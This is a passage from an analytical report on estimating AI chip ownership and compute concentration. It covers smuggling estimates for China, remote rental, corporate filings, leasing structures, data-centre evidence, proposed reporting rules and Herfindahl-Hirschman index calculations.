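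The share of smuggling that investigators detect is the main source of uncertainty. Epoch's median estimate is 25%, based partly on analogy with the detection rates it uses for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, the total smuggled would be 188,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%. Epoch's range for this method is 180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 530,000. The upper limit on the detection rate is unclear, because Epoch gives it as 80% in the main text and 60% in a footnote.

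The estimate also depends heavily on two cases. Allegations about Supermicro servers and about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, account for 89% of the alleged compute. Without them, about 30,000 H100-equivalents would remain.

Epoch's second estimate comes from the resale market inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal and journalists have interviewed sellers. The basic calculation is:

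smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that go through sellers

For 2024, Epoch assumes 38 to 150 sellers with 204 to 12,000 chips each. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, which gives 117,000 chips. If 82% of smuggled chips go through sellers, the total is about 143,000. The range of possible totals is wide because the assumed number of chips per seller varies 59-fold and journalists have seen the sales of only a few sellers. Across both years, this method gives 230,000 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 700,000.

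Combining the two methods may produce too narrow a range. Epoch runs both simulations many times and averages the results, giving more weight to diversion. The top of the combined range is 5.5 times the bottom, compared with about nine times for diversion and ten for resale. Averaging narrows a range this much only if the two methods' errors are largely independent. But both methods rely on some of the same press investigations, so a misleading report could push both estimates in the same direction.

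Epoch took much of its resale method from a 2025 study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips (CNAS 2025). Where sellers gave their stock, the average was about 1,200 GPUs per listing for servers and 400 for separate cards. This implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though they call the data "patchy and likely unreliable". For example, two sellers could have advertised the same chips, and the stock on one date doesn't measure a year's imports.

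The table shows Epoch's comparison of the medians and 90% intervals.

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | not given |
| ChinaTalk | not given | not given | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

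Epoch's median estimate for 2024 is 24% higher than Grunewald and Fist's in number of chips and 54% higher in computing power. The gap in computing power is larger because Epoch thinks more of the chips were H100s and H200s and fewer were older A100s. For 2025, Epoch assumes more Blackwells than ChinaTalk did. The agreement between the three estimates is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk started from Grunewald and Fist's 2024 figure, and Epoch uses their range for the number of sellers that year.

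### Purchases recorded under the wrong owner

In March 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three people connected to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American server builder. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, the indictment alleges a conspiracy to send servers worth $2.5 billion to Chinese customers in 2024 and 2025. The indictment does not name Supermicro, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

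If the allegations are true, every ordinary purchase record named the wrong owner. Nvidia would have recorded a sale to an American server builder, and the builder would have recorded a sale to an intermediary outside China. Prosecutors say the intermediary could not have stored or used so many servers, and that most of them went on to China. Even a researcher with full access to Nvidia's and the builder's accounts would have concluded that the intermediary owned the chips.

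It is also unclear how many servers reached China. Epoch AI reports that the indictment explicitly puts $510 million of servers there in April and May 2025, while FDD gives $150 million for the same two months. Epoch's model allows for $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion over the whole period. $2.5 billion would be about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents.

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, by November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. An estimate based on import records would therefore credit Megaspeed with 50,000 chips, or 37% of its purchases, that nobody has publicly located. They may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or at other sites. Epoch's model includes the possibility that none reached China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive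 Self-Denial* reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them.

Smuggling probably has little effect on estimates for the largest owners. Epoch AI assumes that smuggled chips were not among those it had assigned to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, because most appear to have passed through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies. Had they not been smuggled, they would have been in its category for unlisted owners. Even 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents would be only 8% of the world total at the end of 2025, but they would be most of China's compute.

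### Chinese procurement notices

Chinese public bodies also publish purchase notices, some of which name restricted chips. In 2022, CSET identified 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchase records from 2020, nearly all designed by American companies. Reuters reported in April 2024 that, according to tender documents, ten Chinese organisations had obtained restricted Nvidia chips inside servers from Supermicro, Dell and the Taiwanese company Gigabyte.

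C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. They cost $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. The chips were parts of much larger contracts, so a search of contract titles could easily have missed them, just as it could miss chips bought under American contracts for "IT equipment".

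The procurement notices are useful because they usually name the organisation that will use the chips, which trade data seldom do. C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, but a shipping record may name only an intermediary.

Neither source can measure the total number of smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is thousands of times larger than the 56 chips, and C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Private companies such as ByteDance don't have to publish tenders, and public buyers can leave out the chip's name. A notice may also describe a planned purchase that never takes place. If fewer notices name Nvidia chips, buyers may have switched to Huawei or become more discreet.

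### Compute rented abroad

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without importing any. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there. According to Fortune (2025), they planned to take the finished models back to China. Customs data would correctly show that the chips were in Malaysia, and an ownership database would show who owned the data centre, but neither would show the Chinese user. The owner can also be American. Epoch AI names ByteDance as an Oracle cloud customer.

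Estimates of how much compute Chinese companies rent vary widely. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that remote access made up more than a third of China's compute, which it put at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That leaves less than 1.9 million in China itself, close to the 2 million that Epoch's smuggling estimate implies. In November, ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* gave the share as two-fifths. Shortly afterwards, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and lowered the share to about a fifth. It estimated a higher share, a third, of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models, because rented chips are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

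AI models may also provide evidence of which chips their developers used. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese developers show signs of Blackwell chips. The developers could have obtained these chips only by renting or smuggling them, but the analysis can't show which.

Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad legally until the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on 16 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, or 300 B300s. The limit applies to any company whose ultimate parent is Chinese, wherever its office is, and to intermediaries that knowingly serve such companies. Existing data centres have 90 days to obtain licences. The rule also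 requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although buyers with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month.

The rule doesn't currently cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. Direct sales to China still require licences. Nvidia is allowed to sell small numbers of H200s to specific Chinese customers, but the chips must first be inspected in the United States and are subject to a 25% tariff. When Nvidia reported its results for the quarter to April 2026, it did not know whether China would let the chips in.

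A cloud bill is a poor way to tell whether a customer is over the new limit, because rental prices vary so much. Renting 760 H100-equivalents for a year could cost from $9 million to $30 million.

Forecasts of the rule's effect depend on whether they count compute by where the chips are or by who uses them. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against rental and smuggling, together with an end to H200 licences, would widen America's lead in compute in 2027 from six times China's total to 12 times. Half of the compute that Chinese companies would otherwise have that year would therefore come from those three sources. But Rhodium compares all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms anywhere. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Virginia would count for both countries, and chips that an American company uses in Malaysia would count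 for neither.

The rule should produce better records of who uses these chips, because data centres must answer questions about their customers and exporters must report some shipments. BIS expects about 100 more licence applications a year. But US law generally keeps licence applications confidential, so outside researchers may see few of the new records.

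## Private buyers and independent checks

Many of the companies that buy, finance or rent AI chips never publish accounts. In 2026 the public learned more about two frontier developers, Anthropic and xAI, when Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, sold shares on the stock market. For most other private buyers, researchers have to rely on suppliers' accounts or on evidence from the data centres.

### Who has to publish accounts

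In the United States, a company must file regular accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if its shares trade on an exchange or it has sold registered securities, such as bonds, to the public. A company with more than $10 million of assets must also file once it has 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who don't meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise. Other private companies can raise billions of dollars from large investors without publishing their accounts.

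Some countries require more disclosure from private companies. British limited companies must file accounts on a public register every year, so Nscale, a British neocloud, has to publish some figures even if its shares don't trade on an exchange.

A US company that wants to list its shares on an exchange files a Form S-1, which describes its business, finances and risks. The company can submit drafts confidentially, but it must publish the form and all drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026) became public on 20 May, and its shares began trading in June. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) followed on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

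In June, OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of its paperwork to go public, but it had no date for a share sale. OpenAI said some of its plans are "likely easier as a private company", according to Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the company would not list in 2026.

These rules require companies to disclose what matters to investors, mainly their finances, large contracts and risks, but none requires them to report how many chips they have.

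### What the filings revealed

SpaceX spent $20.7 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, more than half of it on its AI business, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. SpaceX also disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for compute through May 2029.

*SpaceX*, a newsletter analysis by Robonomics, quotes a figure from the filing that is much more useful for counting chips. SpaceX is to provide Anthropic with about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs at Colossus 1 and 2. Robonomics assumes that Colossus 1 has 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200s, which leaves 95,000 GPUs at Colossus 2. If those are all Blackwells too, the total is about 516,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic is paying about $3.30 an hour for each H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's figures for mid-2026 imply that Anthropic had only about 300,000 H100-equivalents, but SpaceX may not have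 delivered all the GPUs by then.

SpaceX deleted a cost from a draft of its S-1 before the public filing. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that the first two groups of chips at Colossus 2 cost $2.7 million per megawatt to build, about a quarter of the industry benchmark, and that SpaceX could recover its AI infrastructure spending in under a month. But the $2.7 million can't include the chips, because a megawatt supports about 440 B300s, which would cost $19 million at $43,000 each.

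Anthropic spent a total of $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to its filing. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* reports $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first. Spending therefore rose by about two-thirds between the quarters, less than the doubling described in earlier press reports.

These figures also provide a check on Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At $1.95 an hour, the price Epoch used for 2024, the first quarter's spending would pay for only about 780,000, which is below Epoch's entire 90% interval. At $1.30 an hour, the bottom of SemiAnalysis's range for long contracts, it would pay for 1.17 million. Epoch's median is therefore about right only if Anthropic paid close to that lower price. That is possible, because Anthropic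 uses many Trainium chips and TPUs, but it has not disclosed how many of each or their power capacity.

Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of the year went to serving paying customers, and at least 66% went to training, research and internal use.

### Anthropic's future commitments

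Press reports differ widely on how much Anthropic has agreed to spend. The table includes figures from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) and *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, which Mint reprinted from Barron's.

| Total | What it covers | Source |
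|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Spending over a decade, from an earlier confidential prospectus | Reuters, cited by IBTimes UK |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Agreements worth $417 billion, plus capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031 | Fortune, cited by UA.News |
| Up to $807 billion | Commitments and potential spending | MarketWatch, cited by IBTimes UK |
| $895.4 billion | Purchases and leases, from the amended S-1 of 2 November | The Tech Portal |
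| $900.9 billion | Long-term purchase commitments and leases | Barron's, in Mint |

Most of the differences come from what each total includes and which version of the prospectus it uses. Even the largest total omits $150 billion to $175 billion of agreements without fixed dollar amounts.

Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion (8%) of the $895.4 billion within 12 months. If it spent all $69.8 billion on renting chips, it could rent between 1.8 million and 6.1 million H100-equivalents for a year, depending on the rental price.

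The terms of a contract can matter as much as its value. SpaceX said in its filing that either side could end the Anthropic deal with 90 days' notice. Payments of $1.25 billion a month come to $45 billion over three years but less than $4 billion over 90 days. SpaceX could also take the chips back at short notice, so Anthropic had much less secure control of them than an owner would.

By October the terms had changed. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that Anthropic described two agreements costing about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Neither side could give notice before January 2027 on one agreement or March 2027 on the other. A researcher who relied on SpaceX's June prospectus would have underestimated the size of the deal and how long it was secure.

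### The chips without a named owner

Epoch AI assigns a "significant minority" of the world's AI compute to owners it does not name, and most of this is on Nvidia chips. Its other estimates give a rough size for Nvidia's part at the end of 2025:

| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| All Nvidia chips, about two-thirds of the world total | 13.3 million |
| Five hyperscalers, about 60% of Nvidia compute | −8.0 million |
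| CoreWeave | −0.85 million |
| xAI | −0.55 million |
| Official sales to China | −0.4 million |
| Remainder | 3.5 million |

The remainder is about a quarter of all Nvidia compute. It includes the estimated 0.66 million H100-equivalents that smugglers took to China.

Epoch AI thinks neoclouds are most likely the largest group of owners after the hyperscalers. It names Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, and says there are at least dozens more. But neoclouds may not account for most of the remainder. If CoreWeave is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined, those 15 have less than 0.85 million H100-equivalents between them, or under a quarter of the remainder. The rest of it would have to belong to smaller neoclouds, neoclouds in other regions, or other kinds of owner.

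Sovereign AI projects could be another large part of the unnamed group in Epoch's charts. They accounted for 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, which would be roughly 1 million H100-equivalents if they bought the same mix of chips as other customers. Some of these projects are also neoclouds. Other chips in the group belong to national laboratories and to businesses that want to keep their data on their own machines. The group also includes Tesla, although Epoch is confident in its estimate of Tesla's holdings.

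The company that Nvidia moved into its Hyperscale category in 2026 may also be in the remainder. If so, its roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents make up nearly a third of the total.

### Special-purpose vehicles and leases

A special-purpose vehicle can buy chips with investors' money and lease them to a user, which pays over several years. In a joint venture, the user and the investors own the assets together.

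xAI has used a special-purpose vehicle to get Nvidia chips. In January 2026, Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund run by the investment firm Valor Equity Partners, announced a $5.4 billion deal to buy computing equipment, including GB200s, and lease it to an xAI subsidiary. The asset manager Apollo led $3.5 billion of the financing, and Nvidia was an investor in the fund. SpaceX has since bought xAI.

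| Party | Role | What its public accounts can show |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chip maker and investor | Revenue from the chips, and its investments |
| Valor's fund | Legal owner | Nothing, because it is private |
| Apollo | Financier | Its investments, with this one inside a larger total |
| SpaceX | User, through xAI | Lease payments and what it still owes |

If the equipment cost $50,000 per chip, $5.4 billion would buy 108,000 GB200s, or about 273,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had almost exactly that much compute at the end of 2025. The fund may therefore have owned most of the chips there, although the deal may have included other equipment or chips that xAI had yet to install. Epoch credits the chips to xAI, which is reasonable for judging who can run a training job, but a lessor can normally take its equipment back if the user stops paying.

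If SpaceX rents some of these chips to Anthropic, the user, the operator and the legal owner are three separate companies. UA.News describes the GPUs that Anthropic rents as SpaceX's property, which may not be strictly true for all of them.

Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic also has five-year equipment leases for TPUs, so a leasing company may legally own some of the TPUs that Epoch expected Anthropic to own. Anthropic plans to lease capacity as well, at sites where partners provide the land and power and run the data centre. Its lease payments for this programme, which it calls Anthropic Direct, come to $125.2 billion.

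Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana shows how a joint venture affects the accounts of the company that uses the site. In October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80% of the venture, and Meta kept 20%. The venture is to spend about $27 billion on the buildings and on power, cooling and network equipment. Meta will rent the whole site, initially for four years. It has promised to compensate the investors for part of any loss in the site's value if it leaves within the first 16 years.

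Meta doesn't include the venture's full assets and debts in its own accounts. The lenders bought their bonds in a private sale, so the venture doesn't have to publish regular accounts. The $27 billion doesn't include the AI chips, so if Meta buys the chips itself, their cost will still appear in its capital expenditure.

Moving buildings out of capital expenditure makes Epoch's check on Meta harder to interpret. Epoch's figures imply that Meta spent about $25 billion with Nvidia in 2025, or 35% of its $72 billion capital expenditure. If a joint venture had paid for $10 billion of Meta's buildings, the same purchases would have been 41% of the remaining $62 billion. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that Epoch had overestimated Meta's purchases.

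Companies also differ in how they count leases in the capital expenditure figures they announce. A finance lease gives the user most of the benefits and risks of ownership. Microsoft counts the full value of a finance lease when the lease begins, while Meta counts only the repayments as it makes them. If each leased $5 billion of servers this way, Microsoft would report the full $5 billion at once, and Meta would report it over several years.

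### Evidence from data centres

A large data centre is hard to hide, even if its owner is private, because it needs a power supply and cooling equipment. Researchers can count and measure the cooling fans in satellite images to estimate how much heat they can remove. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so researchers can use this figure to estimate how much power the computers could draw. They can then convert the power to a number of chips, as Epoch does for CoreWeave.

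The result again depends on the chip model. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Colossus needed 300 MW for 200,000 chips in March 2025. The same power would run only about 133,000 B300s, so researchers need a company statement, a photograph or a delivery date to identify the chips. Cooling equipment can also be in place months before the chips arrive, and owners install spare units.

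Permits provide further evidence because generators and new buildings usually need official approval, and the applications often give their size. But permits can leave out equipment that is on the site. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an American campaign group, said aerial photographs from early 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus. The local health department later granted a permit for 15. xAI's supporters said the others were temporary and did not need a permit.

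Epoch AI estimates that xAI had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on evidence from the two Memphis sites rather than purchases. About half were at Colossus 1, where the chip counts that Robonomics uses come to 276,000, close to Epoch's 280,000. Both Colossus 1 figures probably depend on xAI's own statements about which chips it installed.

This method counts chips only after they start working, while Epoch counts most hyperscalers' chips on delivery. xAI therefore looks smaller than it would if Epoch counted its purchases, and the chips it had bought but not yet installed are probably among those without a named owner. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, up from about 550,000 at the end of 2025. If it added them at a steady rate and took three months to install each batch, it had already received about 425,000 more by the end of December, which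 would bring its total for that date to nearly 1 million.

Data-centre evidence also can't show who is using the chips. Anthropic took over Colossus 1 without any change that a satellite would detect.

### How much public evidence misses

Pilz and colleagues measured how much of the world's AI compute they could find by searching for individual sites. They searched the web, company announcements and existing lists for AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They found 501 systems with at least 1% of the computing power of the largest one at the time.

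They then compared the total with estimates of chip production and sales. Their dataset covered about 10% of the performance of all AI chips produced up to 2025, and about 15% of the chips held by the largest companies. They put its coverage of all existing AI supercomputers at 10% to 20%. A researcher estimating a world total from the dataset would therefore have to multiply its figures by five to ten.

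Coverage was much better for the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. The dataset included about half of them, probably because companies like to announce their biggest machines. It included few TPUs because Google seldom says where it puts them.

Pilz and colleagues think the dataset is still broadly representative, and a later estimate supports this. The dataset put 75% of AI computing power in the United States and 15% in China, fairly close to the 72% and 10% that Epoch AI estimated from customs records and domestic production. The data may not match as well for individual companies, whose openness varies much more. Epoch now has a database of large AI data centres, but it also covers only a minority of the world's AI compute.

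### Proposals for better records

Governments could fill many of these gaps by requiring companies to report what they already know. The main proposals differ in who would report.

| Proposal | What it would reveal | What it could miss | Most sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from data-centre operators | Chips in place, their location and the main customers | Undeclared sites, and chips in storage | Locations and customers |
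| Access to chip sellers' records | Nearly all new chips and their first buyers | Resale, smuggling and rental | Prices and order sizes |
| A register of chips | The current owner of each chip, and perhaps its location | False entries, and the companies renting the chips | Every company's full holdings |

Reports from operators would add the most information about who uses compute. Companies object that rivals could use such reports to guess when a company will train its next model, and that a list of sites could help spies or saboteurs. These objections are weaker for company totals, since OpenAI has published its own power capacity and SpaceX has disclosed how many GPUs it provides to Anthropic. A government could also keep the reports confidential and publish only national totals.

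The US reporting requirement that President Trump revoked in January 2025 applied to data centres capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit speed. It would have covered the largest training sites but missed many neoclouds. An EU law meant to save energy has a much lower threshold. It requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for about 345 H100s, to report their power capacity and energy use every year. They don't have to report what chips they have, and the EU publishes only combined figures.

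Sellers' records would be the easiest to collect because so few companies design AI chips, and Nvidia already estimates who its final customers are. US exporters must keep records of their foreign sales for five years and show them to the Bureau of Industry and Security on request, but no similar rule covers ordinary sales within the United States, where most of the chips go. Nvidia would have good reason to resist publishing these records, since customers could use each other's prices to bargain. That risk would be much smaller if the records went only to the government.

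Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register in which chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. This could reveal some smuggling, because the last registered owner would have to explain where a missing chip had gone. But a smuggler could file a false entry, so inspectors would need to visit data centres and check serial numbers. Nvidia sold over half a million B300s in one quarter of 2025, which makes checking every chip impractical, but inspectors could check random samples.

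Another objection to a chip register is that foreign customers might buy from countries without one. Even an accurate register would list Valor's fund as the owner of the chips xAI leases, unless it also recorded who operates them. No comprehensive register of AI chips is publicly known to exist. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would instead require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location.

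## Measuring concentration and projecting it

Researchers can combine estimates of who holds AI chips into a single measure of concentration. The simplest is the top-five share, the percentage held by the five largest owners together. For AI compute it was 71% at the end of 2025. This measure doesn't show how holdings are divided among the five, so it would also be 71% if one company had 67% and the next four had 1% each.

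The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) distinguishes between such cases. It is the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares:

HHI = (share of firm 1)² + (share of firm 2)² + (share of firm 3)² + …

A market with one firm scores 10,000, and a market with thousands of tiny firms scores close to 0. Five owners with 14.2% each contribute about 1,000 to the index. One owner with 67% and four with 1% each contribute about 4,500.

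### The index for chip owners

Google has about 25% of the world's AI compute. If the other four hyperscalers split their 46% evenly, each has 11.5%, and the five contribute:

25² + 4 × 11.5² = 625 + 529 = 1,154

The remaining 29% adds little because no single owner has much of it. It would add 140 points if six owners split it equally, and almost nothing if it were spread across hundreds of small owners.

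Oracle, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft do not actually have equal shares. If Oracle has 4% and the other three have 14% each, the five companies contribute 1,229 instead of 1,154. Even with the extra 140, the total is below 1,400.

US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. The threshold was 2,500 until 2023. Google would need about 36% of the world's compute to push the index that high if the other four firms kept 11.5% each. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. An index of 1,154 gives 8.7, so by this measure ownership is about as concentrated as in a market with nine equal firms, although five firms hold 71% of the compute.

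The 1,800 threshold is for judging mergers between competing sellers. Meta buys chips mainly for its own use, so an index that includes Meta doesn't describe the choices of a developer looking for compute to rent. A score below the threshold also doesn't show that such a developer could easily replace its supplier.

### Common suppliers and exclusive contracts

The calculation treats every owner as independent, but most of them buy from Nvidia, whose chips provide about two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Nvidia also has a financial interest in many of its customers. According to its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier AI labs. It also guarantees some neoclouds a minimum revenue, and in return receives part of what they earn above that minimum. The calculation would count ten neoclouds with such deals as ten separate owners.

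An exclusive contract can also give a company control of compute without changing the index. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) describes a data-centre campus in Ohio with about 4.25 gigawatts of planned capacity. OpenAI will lease the campus for 20 years, and it will contain only Nvidia hardware, with some exceptions. Nvidia expects each generation of equipment to include about 1.5 million GPUs. The index would credit these chips to whichever company bought them, but would not show that OpenAI had reserved the site or that rival chip makers could not sell to it.

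Large owners also rent from small ones, as Microsoft does from CoreWeave. When a firm with share *a* gains the use of another firm's share *b*, the index rises by 2 × *a* × *b*. If Microsoft had 14% and rented all of CoreWeave's 4%, an index based on who can use the chips would be 112 points higher than one based on ownership.

### Other layers of the supply chain

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates the index for many of the industries that contribute to AI, from models down to minerals. The table shows some of the results.

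| Layer | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud services | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

Akimitsu squares only the shares of firms named in the data, so each concentration index is a minimum. This makes little difference for packaging, where TSMC's share alone gives 90² = 8,100, and a single rival with the other 10% would raise the index only to 8,200. In memory, three firms hold the whole market. The index is 4,174 and the leader has 57%, so the other two have about 22% and 21%.

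The figures near the top of the table are less reliable. Akimitsu measures model use with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, and warns that the data are a snapshot of one platform. The cloud figure uses revenue as a substitute for installed compute, but that revenue includes ordinary storage and software and leaves out the chips that Google and Meta use themselves. So it is a coincidence that both figures are fairly close to the index for chip owners.

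The same formula can be applied to the estimates of compute from earlier sections, with similarly varied results.

| Market | Shares used | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owners | Google 25%, four others 46% | 1,150 to 1,400 |
| Users of all operating compute | Five frontier developers, 4% to 11% each | 325, plus an unknown amount for other users |
| The five frontier developers alone | 10% to 28% each | 2,215 |
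| Chip designers | Nvidia 67%, Google 20% | about 4,850 |
| Countries where the chips are | United States 72%, China 10% | about 5,300 |

The two rows for users describe the same five developers with the same chips. The index is 325 if the market includes everyone who runs AI chips, but 2,215 if it includes only those five. Most of the difference comes from leaving out the other users, because any market of five firms scores at least 2,000. Akimitsu argues that an index is informative when the market's boundary is drawn where substitution becomes hard. A study of who can train the most advanced models may reasonably leave out a retailer that uses AI chips to recommend products, but its result then depends largely on which developers it includes.

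Akimitsu concludes that competition authorities are paying most attention to the least concentrated part of the industry. They can block a merger between cloud companies but cannot create a second ASML. This is a good argument for studying suppliers, although a high concentration index doesn't by itself show that a supplier can decide who gets compute. TSMC has 90% of advanced packaging, but it packages chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, which choose their own customers.

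Akimitsu also argues that the main danger from concentrated minerals is losing the supply, because minerals are too small a part of a chip's cost for their price to matter much. Memory prices matter more. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in one quarter as it absorbs higher component costs. Nvidia attributes the drop mainly to memory prices, which it says have risen because of demand from AI companies. Prices might also have risen with more than three suppliers, so this doesn't prove that concentration is the cause.

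### Projecting spending from a growth rate

All these figures describe the recent past. To estimate how ownership might change, researchers usually begin by projecting how much companies will spend. The simplest method assumes that growth continues at a constant rate:

spending after *t* years = spending now × (1 + growth rate)^*t*

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $250 billion on capital expenditure in 2024, based on figures in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that hyperscalers' capital expenditure is growing by about 70% a year. At that rate, the four companies would spend $722 billion in 2026, which is within the range they now expect. This match is not a fair test of the method, because the 70% is based partly on 2025 spending and on plans for 2026.

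A third year of 70% growth would bring the total to $1.23 trillion in 2027. At 50% growth it would be $1.08 trillion, and at 84%, the rate Fitzgerald reports for the third quarter of 2026, it would be $1.33 trillion. The differences become much larger over longer periods. In November 2025 Nvidia forecast that the whole industry would spend $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year on AI infrastructure by the end of the decade, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia has since forecast that the five largest hyperscalers will spend $1.3 trillion in 2027. If their spending then grew by 70% a year, those five alone would spend $6.4 trillion in 2030.

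Compute grows faster than spending because chips improve:

growth in new compute = growth in spending × improvement in compute per dollar

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* says that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Hyperscalers' capital expenditure grew by about 70% in 2025, which at that rate would buy 1.7 × 1.3 = 2.2 times as much compute as the year before. New compute in 2025 was actually 2.7 times the previous year's, so either chips improved unusually fast or a larger share of the money went to chips.

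### Adding up companies' guidance

Large listed companies give investors forecasts of their spending, called guidance. Fitzgerald collected the four largest companies' guidance for 2026. The table compares the latest figures with those from the start of the year.

| Company | Latest, October 2026 | First, January 2026 | Change, using midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $200 billion | +10% |
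| Google | $195–205 billion | $175–185 billion | +11% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $115–135 billion | +12% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | about +21% |
| Total | $720–740 billion | over $640 billion | about +14% |

EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same October total. The companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so most of the year's spending is already known. But to meet its guidance, Google still has to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter, up from $51 billion in the third. Meta's spending would have to rise from $35 billion to at least $49 billion.

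Totals for the same quarter can differ because of accounting. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' third-quarter spending at just over $210 billion. The Financial Times' total is $207 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Nearly all of the gap comes from Amazon, for which Fitzgerald gives $78.7 billion, including finance leases, and the Financial Times gives $75.8 billion.

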